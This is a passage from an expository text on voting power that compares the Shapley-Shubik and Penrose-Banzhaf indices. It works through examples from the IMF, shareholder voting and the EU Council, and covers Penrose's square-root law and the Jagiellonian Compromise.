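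Homogeneity is a stronger assumption than the Shapley-Shubik index needs. An old objection to the ordering model is that every member votes yes. In *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, Kurz and Napel (2018) instead let members vote yes or no, one at a time in random order. The pivotal member is the one whose vote settles the result. If A and then C vote no in the body of five, the remaining members have only 50 votes, so the proposal has failed and C is pivotal. Kurz and Napel prove that each member's chance of being pivotal equals its Shapley-Shubik index for every voting rule if and only if the votes are *exchangeable*. This means that the probability of any combination of votes depends only on how many members vote yes, not on who they are.

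Independent coin tosses are also exchangeable, so both indices can describe the same random votes, but they define "pivotal" differently. If C's no vote settles the outcome of a roll call and B, D and E then vote no as well, C could not have saved the proposal by voting yes. C is therefore not pivotal in the Penrose-Banzhaf sense, which takes all the other votes as given.

### Influence or a share of a prize?

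In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) distinguish two meanings of "voting power". *I-power* is a member's influence over whether a proposal passes, when members vote on the merits and the result affects everyone, however they voted. *P-power* is the share a member can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves through bargaining and binding agreements, as parties in a governing coalition divide up the ministries. They assign the Penrose-Banzhaf measure to I-power and the Shapley-Shubik index to P-power. Kovács and colleagues, among others, have adopted this division.

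Most laws are not prizes in this sense. A new rule on air pollution applies to the countries that voted against it as well as those that voted for it. This was Coleman's main criticism of the Shapley-Shubik index. Felsenthal and Machover add that bargaining over a prize makes no sense when voting is secret, because nobody could tell who had earned a share. Like the normalised Banzhaf index, the Shapley-Shubik index gives only relative power. In a committee of five with one vote each, every member's index is 1/5 under both simple majority and unanimity, although the Penrose-Banzhaf measure is six times as high under simple majority as under unanimity.

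Shapley and Shubik claimed that any other way of assigning power would lead to "logical inconsistency". Felsenthal and Machover reply that the proof behind this claim covered cooperative games in general and did not carry over to voting rules alone. Pradeep Dubey supplied a valid proof for voting rules in 1975, but his proof needs the transfer axiom. Felsenthal and Machover are not convinced that the Shapley-Shubik index is the right measure even of P-power. Game theorists have no agreed theory of bargaining among many players, and Shapley and Shubik themselves called the orderings "just a convenient conceptual device".

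### The case for Shapley-Shubik

The best argument for the Shapley-Shubik index starts from members often writing the proposal as well as voting on it. Napel describes supporters joining in order of enthusiasm. The member who completes the majority is the least enthusiastic of those whose votes are necessary, so the others have to win it over with concessions.

He makes this precise with a scale of policies, such as possible levels of a tax. Each member has a favourite point on the scale and prefers policies closer to it. Under simple majority, the favourite point of the *weighted median* member beats any alternative. The median member and everyone who wants a higher tax have a majority against any lower one, and the same holds in the other direction. If the members' favourite points are independent draws from the same distribution, all orderings along the scale are equally likely, and a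 member's chance of being the weighted median is its Shapley-Shubik index. In the council with 48, 37 and 15 votes, each member has a one-in-three chance of getting exactly the policy it wants.

On this reading the Shapley-Shubik index measures influence and involves no prize. The reading also leads to different weights for countries in a council if the citizens of each country tend to agree. Because the draws are independent, members need not think alike, which answers the "clones" objection. The reading does require that the issue fits on one scale and that bargaining ends at the median.

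### The case for Penrose-Banzhaf

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure suits members who can only accept or reject a proposal. Felsenthal and Machover support this with a measure that Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt proposed in 1999, which also uses distances between policies. It records how much closer the outcome is, on average, to a member's favourite policy than to that of a null player. The proposal and the status quo are random points, and each member votes for the nearer one. Felsenthal and Machover show that if the space of policies is perfectly symmetric, such as a circle, and all points are independent and equally likely, this measure equals the Penrose-Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant. It differs from the median model largely in who chooses the proposal.

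Leech tested both indices on shareholder voting in British companies. Case studies and expert opinion indicate that a large minority shareholder can effectively control a company if the other shares are widely scattered, so a good index should give that shareholder a value close to 1. Suppose one shareholder has 400 of 1,000 shares, 600 people have one share each, and a majority is needed to win. The large shareholder is pivotal if between 101 and 500 of the others vote yes. If each of them decides by tossing a coin, about 300 vote yes, so the large shareholder's Penrose-Banzhaf measure is practically 1. The Shapley-Shubik index instead puts the shareholders in a random order. The large shareholder is equally likely to be in any of 601 places and is pivotal in 400 of them, so its index is only 400/601, or about 0.67. Across the companies, Leech found that the Shapley-Shubik index was inconsistent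 with the evidence on control, but found no reason to reject the Banzhaf index.

This result depends on the small shareholders' votes cancelling out, which would not happen if a scandal turned them all against the management. It is still the most direct evidence for choosing between the two indices. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund, relies on Leech's work to recommend against the Shapley-Shubik index where a few large members face many small ones. Practice remains divided, and *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) describes the Shapley-Shubik index as a key tool in network studies of corporate control.

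### Dividing a budget

Neither index is the best choice if members vote on how to split a fixed sum of money. Napel's candidate is the *nucleolus*, which Schmeidler introduced in 1969. For any proposed split, a winning coalition's dissatisfaction is the whole sum minus what its members would get. The nucleolus is the split that minimizes the greatest dissatisfaction, then the second greatest, and so on.

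In the body of five, it gives A 3/8 of the money, B 2/8 and the small members 1/8 each. Every minimal winning coalition (A and B, A with two small members, or B with all three) then gets 5/8, and any other split would leave at least one of them with less. B gets twice as much as each small member because A can complete a majority with either B or two small members. A's share is 37.5 per cent, well below its Shapley-Shubik index of 45 per cent.

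Napel justifies the nucleolus with bargaining models in which a randomly chosen member proposes a split and offers money only to the members whose votes it needs. Maria Montero found that if the members' chances of being the proposer equal their shares in the nucleolus, their expected payoffs also equal those shares. Napel also cites a 2016 study of the EU that supports the nucleolus empirically.

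### When do the two rankings agree?

Under weighted voting, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure and the Shapley-Shubik index always rank the members in the same order. Suppose i has at least as many votes as j. If j can turn a losing coalition that contains neither of them into a winning one, so can i. If j can do this for a coalition that contains i, replacing i with j gives a coalition with no more votes, which still loses, and adding i makes it win. So each of j's swings corresponds to a different swing of i with a coalition of the same size. As Powers (2017) notes in *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System*, a member with at least as many swings at every size ranks at least as high on any index that weights swings by size.

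The two indices can rank members differently when a proposal has to pass two tests at once. Napel cites an example from Straffin with eight members. A proposal needs the support of at least two of members 1 to 4 and three votes from members 5 to 8. Member 5 has two votes, and members 6 to 8 have one each.

| Other members voting yes | Swings of member 1 | Swings of member 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
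| 4 | 12 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 22 |
| Penrose-Banzhaf measure | 0.188 | 0.172 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 0.093 | 0.105 |

Member 1 has more swings overall, but member 6 has more with large coalitions, which count for more in the Shapley-Shubik index.

Such reversals are rare, and Powers found none between the two indices in the US legislative system. Both rank the president first, followed by a senator, the vice president and a member of the House. Even when the indices agree on the order, their values can differ greatly, as in the Security Council.

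### Which index for which decision?

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is the natural choice for a yes-or-no vote on a fixed proposal that affects winners and losers alike. The Shapley-Shubik index is better suited to cases when members negotiate a policy along a scale, and the nucleolus to cases when they share out money.

The choice of index is hardest for bodies that do all of these, such as the EU Council. Felsenthal and Machover favour the Penrose-Banzhaf measure for the Council, where the two indices give the member states different shares. Napel's argument about concessions also applies there, since ministers can bargain over a text before they vote. Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz reject the division between influence and prize as a reason for choosing an index, and argue that the objections to the Shapley-Shubik index as a measure of prizes are not sufficiently justified. Das, by contrast,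 claims in *An Analysis of the Intrinsic Differences Between the Commonly Applied Voting Power Techniques* that the Shapley-Shubik index has a fundamental flaw that restricts its use. Napel considers most debates about which index is "better" futile and cites the game theorist Robert Aumann, who likened such concepts to road, political and geological maps of the same country.

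## How closely does power follow voting weight?

Under weighted voting, a member with more votes never has less power than one with fewer, but the difference in their power depends on the threshold. The table gives the Penrose-Banzhaf measures at every threshold above 50 for the body whose members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes.

| Threshold (votes) | A (35 votes) | B (20 votes) | C, D, E (15 votes each) | Power to act |
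|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50, up to 55 | 11/16 | 5/16 | 3/16 | 13/32 |
| Above 55, up to 65 | 10/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 | 12/32 |
| Above 65, up to 70 | 8/16 | 6/16 | 2/16 | 8/32 |
| Above 70, up to 80 | 5/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 5/32 |
| Above 80, up to 85 | 4/16 | 4/16 | 2/16 | 4/32 |
| Above 85 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/32 |

If the body raises its threshold from 51 to 66 votes, only B gains power. At 51, A and two small members can pass a proposal without B, because they have 65 votes. At 66, they are one vote short and B's support is enough to pass it. There are three possible pairs of small members, so B gains three swings. It loses two because it can no longer reach the threshold with A alone (55 votes) or with the three small members (65 votes).

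Raising the quota to 66 makes A a veto player, since the other four have only 65 votes between them. But A's Penrose-Banzhaf measure falls from 11/16 to 8/16, because many more proposals now fail whatever A does. A's power to prevent action rises from 11/13 to 1, while its power to initiate action falls from 11/19 to 1/3.

As the threshold rises, the power to act never increases, but B's measure goes up and down. At a threshold of 56 or 71, B's 20 votes give it no more power than 15 would. Above 85, the rule requires unanimity, so all five members have equal power.

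### Penrose's limit theorem

Penrose argued in his 1952 book that such jumps largely disappear in big bodies that decide by simple majority. If there are many members and none is dominant, the ratio between two members' power approaches the ratio between their weights. Lindner and Machover (2003), in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, give his approximation as

> measure ≈ weight × √(2 ÷ (π × sum of all members' squared weights))

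If there are many other members and each votes by coin toss, the total of their yes votes follows a bell curve centred on half their combined weight. A member is pivotal if this total falls just below the threshold, within a range as wide as the member's own weight. Under simple majority this range lies at the top of the curve, which is almost flat, so the probability of being pivotal is the width of the range multiplied by a height that is practically the same for every member. A member with twice the votes has a range twice as wide and is therefore pivotal twice as often.

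Penrose only sketched an argument that, as a voting body grows, the ratio of two members' Penrose-Banzhaf power approaches the ratio of their weights. Lindner and Machover proved this for a threshold of one half, provided that the weights are whole numbers from a finite list and that the weights that keep recurring as the body grows have no common divisor greater than 1. They proved the same limit for the Shapley-Shubik index at any fixed threshold short of unanimity, provided that each member's share of the votes shrinks towards zero while the combined share of all members with the same weight does not.

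Napel gives two cases in which the limit fails. In one, a member with 51 per cent of the votes remains a dictator under simple majority, however many members share the other 49 per cent.

In the other case, one member has one vote and every other member has two. With four members there are seven votes, so any two of the larger members have a majority and the small member is a null player. With five members there are nine votes, so any three members have a majority but no two do, and the small member is as powerful as the rest. As more members join, the small member keeps alternating between no power and equal power, so the ratio of its power to a larger member's never converges to one half, the ratio of their weights. The only recurring weight is 2, which violates Lindner and Machover's condition on divisors. Luxembourg was a null player in 1958 for a similar reason.

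Lindner and Machover considered such cases contrived. They conjectured that, for weights and thresholds chosen at random, the limit holds with probability 1 for both indices. Chang, Chua and Machover (2005), in *L S Penrose's limit theorem: tests by simulation*, found support for this at every threshold below 100 per cent for the Shapley-Shubik index, but only at 50 per cent for the Penrose-Banzhaf index.

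Kurz (2018), in *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index*, considered a body with equal numbers of one-vote and two-vote members. He showed that as the body grows, a two-vote member's power approaches twice that of a one-vote member only if the threshold is one half. At a threshold of 85 per cent, the ratio approaches 1.6. Few coalitions win at such a high threshold, and most of those that do only just reach it, so losing a one-vote member defeats them nearly as often as losing a two-vote member.

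The Shapley-Shubik index avoids this problem because Straffin's homogeneity model averages over the members' common probability of voting yes. As that probability goes from 0 to 1, the bell curve moves from zero votes to all the votes and passes every threshold. Wherever the threshold is, a member is pivotal over a range of probabilities about as wide as its share of the votes. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* cites a related 2014 proof by Jelnov and Tauman that, if every division of the votes among the members is equally likely, the expected ratio of a member's Shapley-Shubik index to its weight approaches 1 as the body grows.

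### Many members are not enough

In real councils, power is often nearly proportional to voting weight. Lindner and Machover found that under the Nice Treaty's voting rule for an EU Council of 27, every country's share of normalised power was within 10 per cent of its share of the votes. Under an alternative rule with a threshold nearer one half, the difference was at most 1 per cent.

The number of members is nevertheless a poor guide to how closely power follows weight. Leech (2010), in *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies*, compares two companies listed in London, both with many shareholders. In Conder Group, the largest shareholder had 35 per cent of the shares and 92 per cent of normalised power, while the second largest had 12.5 per cent of the shares and 0.3 per cent of the power. In Aurora, whose shares were widely spread, the largest shareholder had 2.9 per cent of the shares and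 3.0 per cent of the power.

Leech therefore proposes replacing the number of members with an *effective number*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. A body of 100 equal members has an effective number of 100, while the body of five with unequal weights has about 4.3. Penrose had used the same quantity to derive his approximation. Leech argues that, for both indices and whatever the threshold, power ratios approach weight ratios as the effective number grows.

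Penrose-Banzhaf power does not always follow voting weight, even when the effective number of members is large. In Kurz's body of one-vote and two-vote members, the effective number grows without limit, yet the ratio of a two-vote member's power to a one-vote member's stays away from 2 at every threshold except one half. Kurz also gives a counterexample for simple majority, in which one member has 242 votes and 2,662 others have one vote each. The large member has 8 per cent of the votes, and the effective number is about 138. If the small members vote by tossing coins, the number voting yes will almost certainly be between 1,210 and 1,451, the range in which the large member is pivotal. The large member has more than 99.9 per cent of normalised power.

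Penrose's approximation fails here because the large member's range covers nearly the whole bell curve instead of a narrow strip at the top. The approximation works only when a member's weight is small compared with the square root of the sum of the others' squared weights. In this example the weight is 242 and the square root is about 52.

### The International Monetary Fund

Each of the 191 members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has the same number of basic votes, plus one for every 100,000 Special Drawing Rights (the IMF's unit of account) of its quota. Here "quota" means a country's financial contribution, not the threshold for passing a decision. The IMF publishes the resulting vote shares as "voting power", although they are weights.

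According to *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025), the Board of Governors, the highest body of the International Monetary Fund, requires 50, 70 or 85 per cent of the votes, depending on the importance of the decision. The United States has 16.49 per cent, so the other 190 members, with 83.51 per cent between them, cannot reach 85 per cent without it.

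Dóra Petróczy of Hungary's central bank calculated every member's normalised Banzhaf index in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*. The table shows a selection.

| | United States | Japan | Italy | Brazil | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.14% | 3.02% | 2.22% | 0.29% |
| Share of power, 50% threshold | 23.26% | 5.54% | 2.78% | 2.05% | 0.27% |
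| Share of power, 85% threshold | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.81% | 2.58% | 0.48% |

At a 50 per cent threshold, the United States has a far larger share of power than of votes, and the other countries in the table have a slightly smaller one. The Fund's effective number of members is only about 21. If each of the other members votes by tossing a coin, their yes votes average 41.8 per cent of the total, with a standard deviation of about seven points. The United States is pivotal when those yes votes are between 33.5 and 50 per cent of the total, which happens about three times in four.

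The figures for 85 per cent give Japan the same share of power as the United States, the only country with a veto. Every winning coalition needs the United States, so it has as many swings as there are winning coalitions. Dividing another country's index by the US index gives the proportion of winning coalitions that would fail without that country. This is practically 100 per cent for Japan, 97 per cent for Italy and 89 per cent for Brazil. With coin-toss voting, fewer than one coalition in 10,000 reaches 85 per cent, and those that do have so few votes to spare that losing any large country would usually defeat them.

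The United States can block a proposal that every other government supports, but Japan cannot. The Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020) reports that the Fund's Executive Board, which handles daily business, typically decides by consensus. Where most members usually agree, being able to block alone matters much more than the normalised index suggests, because the index assumes random voting.

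Petróczy mainly asked which threshold would bring power closest to the existing vote shares. She calculated the indices for thresholds from 50 to 87 per cent and compared them with the vote shares in several ways. Two of her measures sum the squared or absolute differences across countries, so they depend mostly on large members. A third takes the largest ratio between any country's share of power and its share of votes, in either direction, so the same relative discrepancy counts equally for Luxembourg and Japan.

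The best threshold was 59 per cent on the absolute differences and 58 per cent on the other two measures. At 58 per cent, the United States has 16.93 per cent of the power, and no country's share of power is more than about 3 per cent above or below its share of the votes. The range in which the United States is pivotal runs from 41.5 to 58 per cent. This covers only the upper half of the bell curve, so the United States is pivotal about half the time instead of three quarters. Ruff's 2009 formula, the average of 1 and the square root of the sum of the squared vote shares, gives a similar threshold of 60.9 per cent.

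A 58 per cent quota matches power to vote shares more closely, but only 26 per cent of all coalitions then win, compared with about half under simple majority. This trade-off is worthwhile only if the vote shares are the right target, and Petróczy notes that they differ substantially from the shares the Fund's own economic formula would give.

She argues that a threshold is easier to change than weights, because weights are usually tied to agreements or economic data. That is doubtful for the IMF, whose thresholds are part of its founding treaty. An amendment needs the consent of members with 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States could veto a reform that would cut its share of power by more than a quarter.

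### Less weight, more power

A member can also gain power while losing votes. In the earlier council with 52, 33 and 15 votes and a simple majority, the first member is a dictator. If the members renegotiate the weights to 48, 38 and 14, any two of them have a majority. The third member has lost a vote, but its measure rises from 0 to 1/2.

This is the *paradox of redistribution*, in which a member's power rises even though its weight falls. The third member gained because the first lost its absolute majority. The paradox arises only when one compares two rules.

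Fischer and Schotter proved in 1978 that no weighted voting system with at least seven members is free of the paradox. In 1980, Dreyer and Schotter found it in a proposed change to the IMF's rules, which would have lowered the voting weight of 38 countries while raising their Banzhaf index. A government that judges a reform only by its own share of the votes could therefore oppose a change that would benefit it.

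### Finding weights for a desired distribution of power

Someone designing a council may start with a distribution of power that seems fair and look for the weights and threshold that produce it. This is called the *inverse problem*. An exact solution rarely exists, because a given number of members allows only finitely many voting rules, but there are infinitely many possible target distributions.

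With three members, every possible yes-or-no rule leads to one of four distributions of normalised power:

- 100, 0 and 0 per cent
- 50, 50 and 0 per cent
- 60, 20 and 20 per cent
- a third each

Suppose that three members with 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes want power in the same proportions. Of the four possible distributions of power, the closest is 50, 50 and 0 per cent, whether one adds up absolute or squared differences. Anyone who cares about relative differences would reject it because it leaves the third member with no power, so the choice of distance measure is part of the problem.

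Adding members usually makes it easier to match a target distribution of power, but not always. Kurz (2012), in *On the inverse power index problem*, looked for weights that would give one member 75 per cent of normalised power, another 25 per cent and the rest none. With three members, the best weights are 2, 1 and 1 with a threshold of 3, which give 60, 20 and 20 per cent. The absolute differences from the target add up to 40 percentage points. With 16 members, the best possible total is still 37.8 points. When two members have almost all the power, the others hardly matter, and two members on their own can only split power equally or leave one with all of it.

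There is an exact solution if the threshold is itself random, as Dubey and Shapley pointed out in 1979. The members use the target shares as their weights and, before each vote, draw a threshold between 50 and 100 per cent of the total, with all values equally likely. In the body of five, the threshold falls between 50 and 55 a tenth of the time, between 55 and 65 a fifth of the time, and so on. A's average measure over the six rows of the table for that body is

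> (11 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3) ÷ 16 = 0.35

B's average is 0.20 and each small member's is 0.15, so power matches weight exactly. Few governments would want a threshold drawn by lot, and Napel notes that such rules do not seem to play any role in practice.

With a fixed threshold, finding the best approximation requires a search. For up to nine members, a computer can check a complete list of weighted voting rules. For larger bodies, *integer linear programming* describes the rule by yes-or-no variables, one for each coalition, and can rule out whole groups of candidate rules at once. This method guarantees the best answer if it finishes, but in Kurz's example it took 0.17 seconds for three members and more than two days for 16.

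Most people therefore use *hill climbing*. This method starts with weights equal to the target shares, calculates the resulting power, raises the weights of members with too little power and lowers those of members with too much, and repeats until no small change improves the match. Kurz and Napel (2012), in *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem*, report that such methods often give excellent results, but they can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best. This risk is smaller in larger bodies with reasonably even weights, where the limit theorem makes the target shares a good starting point. One can also leave the weights at the target and adjust only the threshold, as Petróczy did for the IMF and as others have proposed for the EU Council with square-root weights.

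## Why would a council use square-root weights?

The inverse problem starts from a target distribution of power, which someone has to choose. For councils whose members represent countries of different sizes, Penrose proposed that each country's power should be proportional to the square root of its population, rather than to the population itself, which most people find more natural at first. The argument for the square root starts from the influence of individual citizens.

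In *two-tier voting*, citizens vote within their country, and a representative then casts all of the country's weight in a council. Because the representative cannot split that weight, a country where 51 per cent favour a proposal counts the same as one where everybody does. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, assume that a minister in the EU Council always votes as the majority at home would. They call this an idealisation, and Kirsch (2007), in *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, admits that it may be a little naive.

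### One citizen's chance of deciding a national vote

Suppose a country has n voters with one vote each and decides by simple majority. Let n be odd, so that n = 2j + 1. One citizen's vote decides the outcome only if the other 2j voters split evenly, with j on each side. Under the random voting model, all 2^(2j) combinations of their votes are equally likely. The number of even splits is (2j)! ÷ (j!)², so the citizen's Penrose-Banzhaf measure is

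> (2j)! ÷ [(j!)² × 2^(2j)]

This is 1/2 for three voters, 3/8 for five and about 8 per cent for 101. For larger numbers one can use Stirling's formula, which approximates the factorial m! by (m/e)^m × √(2πm). The measure then becomes

> [(2j/e)^(2j) × √(4πj)] ÷ [(j/e)^(2j) × 2πj × 2^(2j)]

The powers of j and e cancel, along with the factor 2^(2j). What remains is √(4πj) ÷ 2πj, which equals 1/√(πj). Since j is about half of n,

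> measure ≈ √(2 ÷ (πn))

The approximation is the same when n is even. Under the random voting model, a citizen's chance of being decisive at home is inversely proportional to the square root of the population, which is Penrose's *square-root law*. The chance is about 1 in 1,250 in a country with a million voters and about 1 in 12,500 in one with 100 million voters, so a hundredfold increase in population makes each citizen only ten times less likely to be decisive.

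With a hundred times as many voters, the chance is only about ten times smaller. If a million people toss coins, the number of heads nearly always lies within about 1,000 of half a million. This band widens with the square root of the number of people, and an exact tie becomes less likely at the same rate. To persuade sceptics, Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, compared the law to a random walk. A particle that moves one step left or right at random each time has exactly the same chance of being back where it started after 2j steps as 2j voters have of splitting evenly.

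### From the citizen to the council

A citizen can influence the council's decision only by being decisive at home while the country is pivotal in the council. These two events are independent, because one depends only on votes inside the country and the other only on votes elsewhere. The citizen's *indirect power* is therefore the product of their probabilities:

> indirect power ≈ √(2 ÷ (πn)) × the country's Penrose-Banzhaf measure in the council

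A citizen's chance of deciding the national vote is inversely proportional to the square root of the country's population. Citizens of all countries therefore have equal indirect power only if each country's voting power in the council is proportional to the square root of its population.

In Penrose's own example, a nation of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million. A citizen of the larger nation is decisive in about one in 25,000 national votes, and a citizen of the smaller one in about one in 2,500. If council votes were proportional to population, the larger nation would have a hundred times as many, and each of its citizens would have ten times the influence of a citizen of the smaller nation, assuming that power followed weight. With one vote per nation, a citizen of the larger nation would have a tenth of the influence of a citizen of the smaller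 one.

A country's voting power is often not proportional to its weight, so giving countries votes in proportion to population can make their citizens' power even more unequal. Życzkowski and Słomczyński imagine a union of nine countries, one with 80 million people and eight with 10 million each. Suppose each country has one vote for every 10 million people and a proposal needs more than half of the 16 votes. The large country can pass a proposal with the support of any one small country, and the small countries can pass nothing without it. The large country is therefore pivotal with probability 255/256. A small country is pivotal only if the large one votes yes and all the other small ones vote no, which happens with probability 1/256. Compared with a citizen of a small country, a citizen of the large country is 2.8 times less likely to be decisive at home but has about 90 times the indirect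 power.

Machover (2007) writes in *Penrose's square-root rule and the EU Council of Ministers* that he and Felsenthal published the first academic journal article to apply the square-root law to the EU Council. It appeared in 1997, half a century after Penrose's article. A few bodies already allocate votes by the square-root law, including the International Genetics Federation, the International Mycological Association and the World Federalist Movement (Słomczyński and Życzkowski, *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*).

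### Overriding the popular majority

Felsenthal and Machover point out in *Enlargement of the EU and Weighted Voting in its Council of Ministers* that people often confuse two democratic aims, equal influence and majority rule. In a two-tier system, the council can approve something that most citizens oppose. Suppose a union consists of one country with 36 million citizens and another with 4 million. If 19 million people in the larger country support a proposal and everybody else opposes it, the larger country votes yes and the proposal passes, although 21 million of the 40 million citizens are against it. Square-root weights would not prevent this, because they would give the larger country six votes and the smaller one two, so the larger country would still decide every vote alone.

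Felsenthal and Machover (1999), in *Minimizing the mean majority deficit*, looked for the council rule with the smallest average *majority deficit*, which is the number of citizens in the majority minus the number who agree with the council's decision. The deficit is 2 million in the example, and it is zero whenever the council follows the majority. Its average over all combinations of citizens' votes reflects both how often a council overrides the majority and by how much. Felsenthal and Machover proved the second square-root rule, a conjecture of Peter Morriss that this average is smallest if countries' weights are proportional to the square roots of their populations and the threshold is one half.

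To see why, consider how many people a minister's vote really represents. If 510,000 citizens of a country want a proposal and 490,000 do not, a yes vote pleases 20,000 more people than it disappoints. With three voters who toss coins, the margin is 3 in a quarter of cases and 1 in the rest, so it averages 1.5. In general, the average margin is the number of voters multiplied by each voter's chance of being decisive:

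> n × √(2 ÷ (πn)) = √(2n ÷ π)

The average margin is about 800 for a million voters and about 8,000 for 100 million. The council knows only how each country voted, not the margin. It can best estimate the popular balance by adding the average margins of the countries that voted yes and subtracting those of the countries that voted no. If it passes proposals exactly when the result is positive, it uses weighted voting with square-root weights and a simple majority.

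Kirsch obtained the same weights by asking which rule brings the council's vote closest, on average, to the result of a popular vote in the whole union. The best weight for a country is its expected margin between yes and no votes, even if its citizens influence one another, as long as different countries vote independently. The expected margin grows with the square root of the population if citizens vote independently, and it can still do so if they influence one another weakly enough.

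Życzkowski and Słomczyński illustrate the second rule with a union of seven countries whose populations add up to 100 million.

| Countries | Population of each | Citizens in favour, in each | Square-root weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small | 1 million | 2/3 million | 1 |
| Three medium | 16 million | 4 million | 4 |
| One large | 49 million | 25 million | 7 |

Only 39 million citizens support the proposal. The large country and the three small ones vote yes, and they make up four of the seven countries and 52 per cent of the population. A rule that requires a majority of both countries and population would pass the proposal, but square-root weights with a simple majority would reject it, since it gets only 10 of the 22 votes.

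The opposite case is just as easy to construct. If the three medium countries each favour a proposal by 9 million to 7 million and everybody else opposes it, only 27 million citizens want it. Square-root weights pass it with 12 votes out of 22, while a rule based on population rejects it. The argument for square-root weights is therefore about averages, which depend on how likely each pattern of opinion is.

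### Why the threshold matters

The first argument is about power and the second is about weights. Square-root weights do not automatically make each country's power proportional to the square root of its population. In the union of nine countries, square-root weights would give the large country √8, or about 2.83, times the votes of a small one. The table compares four rules for that union under the random voting model.

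| Rule | Measure of the large country | Measure of each small country | Indirect power of a citizen of the large country (small country = 1) | Average majority deficit (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population weights, simple majority | 255/256 | 1/256 | 90 | 1,450 |
| One vote each, simple majority | 70/256 | 70/256 | 0.35 | 1,310 |
| Square-root weights, simple majority | 182/256 | 42/256 | 1.5 | 850 |
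| Square-root weights, 68.5 per cent | 92/256 | 36/256 | 0.9 | 2,340 |

Square-root weights with a simple majority give the smallest average majority deficit in the table, but a citizen of the large country still has 50 per cent more power than a citizen of a small one. Raising the threshold to 68.5 per cent almost equalises the citizens' power, but nearly triples the deficit, because the council rejects many proposals that most people want. The deficits are tiny compared with the population of 160 million because the result is nearly always close when citizens vote by coin toss.

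Felsenthal and Machover showed that the smaller the average deficit, the larger the citizens' total indirect power. A council can therefore aim to give citizens more power in total or to divide it more equally, and these aims may require different thresholds. For an EU of 27 members with square-root power, Machover reports that the average deficit rises quickly with the threshold and levels off at about 77 per cent.

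Życzkowski and Słomczyński gave priority to equality. In 2004 they calculated the normalised Banzhaf index of the 25 countries that were about to make up the EU, using square-root weights and a range of thresholds. At low thresholds, large countries had a larger share of power than of votes, and at high thresholds they had a smaller one. At a threshold of 62 per cent, the two shares differed by no more than about 0.01 percentage points for any country. Germany had 10.37 per cent of the votes and 10.36 per cent of the power, and Malta had 0.72 per cent of both. At this threshold, which they called the *critical point*, anyone can read a country's share of power directly from its votes.

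They also tested whether this result was specific to Europe by using invented unions with random populations. Every one had a best threshold, which averaged 66.0 per cent for unions of ten countries and 61.4 per cent for unions of 26. The Shapley-Shubik index has no comparable best threshold.

For square-root weights, the critical threshold is approximately

> ½ × (1 + √(total population) ÷ sum of the countries' square roots)

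The formula comes from the bell curve of the total weight of the yes votes. The curve is centred on half the total weight of all members, and its standard deviation is half the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Since each weight is the square root of a population, the squared weights add up to the total population. The formula therefore places the threshold one standard deviation above the centre. Ruff's formula, which gave 60.9 per cent for the IMF, is the same rule for any set of weights.

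The threshold should be one standard deviation from the centre because power is then almost proportional to weight. For a given weight, a member's power depends on the height, at the threshold, of the bell curve of the other members' combined votes. Leaving out a large member makes this curve noticeably narrower, so it is higher in the middle and lower in the tails, but its height hardly changes one standard deviation from the centre. A threshold near the centre therefore favours large members, and one far out favours small members.

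The threshold also determines how easily the council can act. As the number of countries grows, the power to act approaches about 15.9 per cent, the share of a bell curve that lies more than one standard deviation above its centre. For the 25-member EU, the power to act was 16.6 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent under the rules of the Nice Treaty.

The EU's 27 member states had about 450 million inhabitants at the start of 2025. With populations in millions, the square root of the total is 21.2. The square roots of the individual populations range from 9.1 for Germany to 0.8 for Malta and add up to 91.6. The critical threshold is therefore ½ × (1 + 21.2 ÷ 91.6), or 61.6 per cent. Under square-root weights, Germany, with almost 19 per cent of the population, would have 10.0 per cent of the votes. Poland, with 8 per cent of the population, would have 6.6 per cent of the votes, and Malta,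 with 0.1 per cent of the population, would have 0.8 per cent.

Populations change every year, so Życzkowski and Słomczyński later proposed a threshold that depends only on the number of countries, M. They averaged their formula over all possible ways to divide a population among M countries and obtained approximately ½ + 1/√(πM). For 27 countries this gives 60.9 per cent, less than one percentage point below the figure based on actual populations.

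### The Jagiellonian Compromise

Życzkowski, a physicist, and Słomczyński, a mathematician, worked at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, and Polish journalists named their proposal the *Jagiellonian Compromise*. Under it, a country's votes are proportional to the square root of its population, and a proposal passes if the votes in favour reach the critical threshold. According to *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008), about 50 scientists endorsed it in 2004 in an open letter to the governments of the member states, titled "Scientists for a democratic Europe".

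The compromise was between two rules that governments were then arguing about. The Nice Treaty of 2001 gave Germany 29 votes, the same as France, Italy and the United Kingdom, although Germany had over 20 million more people than any of them. It gave Spain and Poland 27 each. The draft Constitution of 2003 replaced these votes with a double test, which required a majority of the countries, representing 60 per cent of the population, to support a proposal. This raised Germany's normalised power from 8.6 to 13.4 per cent and cut Poland's from 8.1 to 6.7. The square-root rule would have given Germany 10.4 per cent and Poland 7.1.

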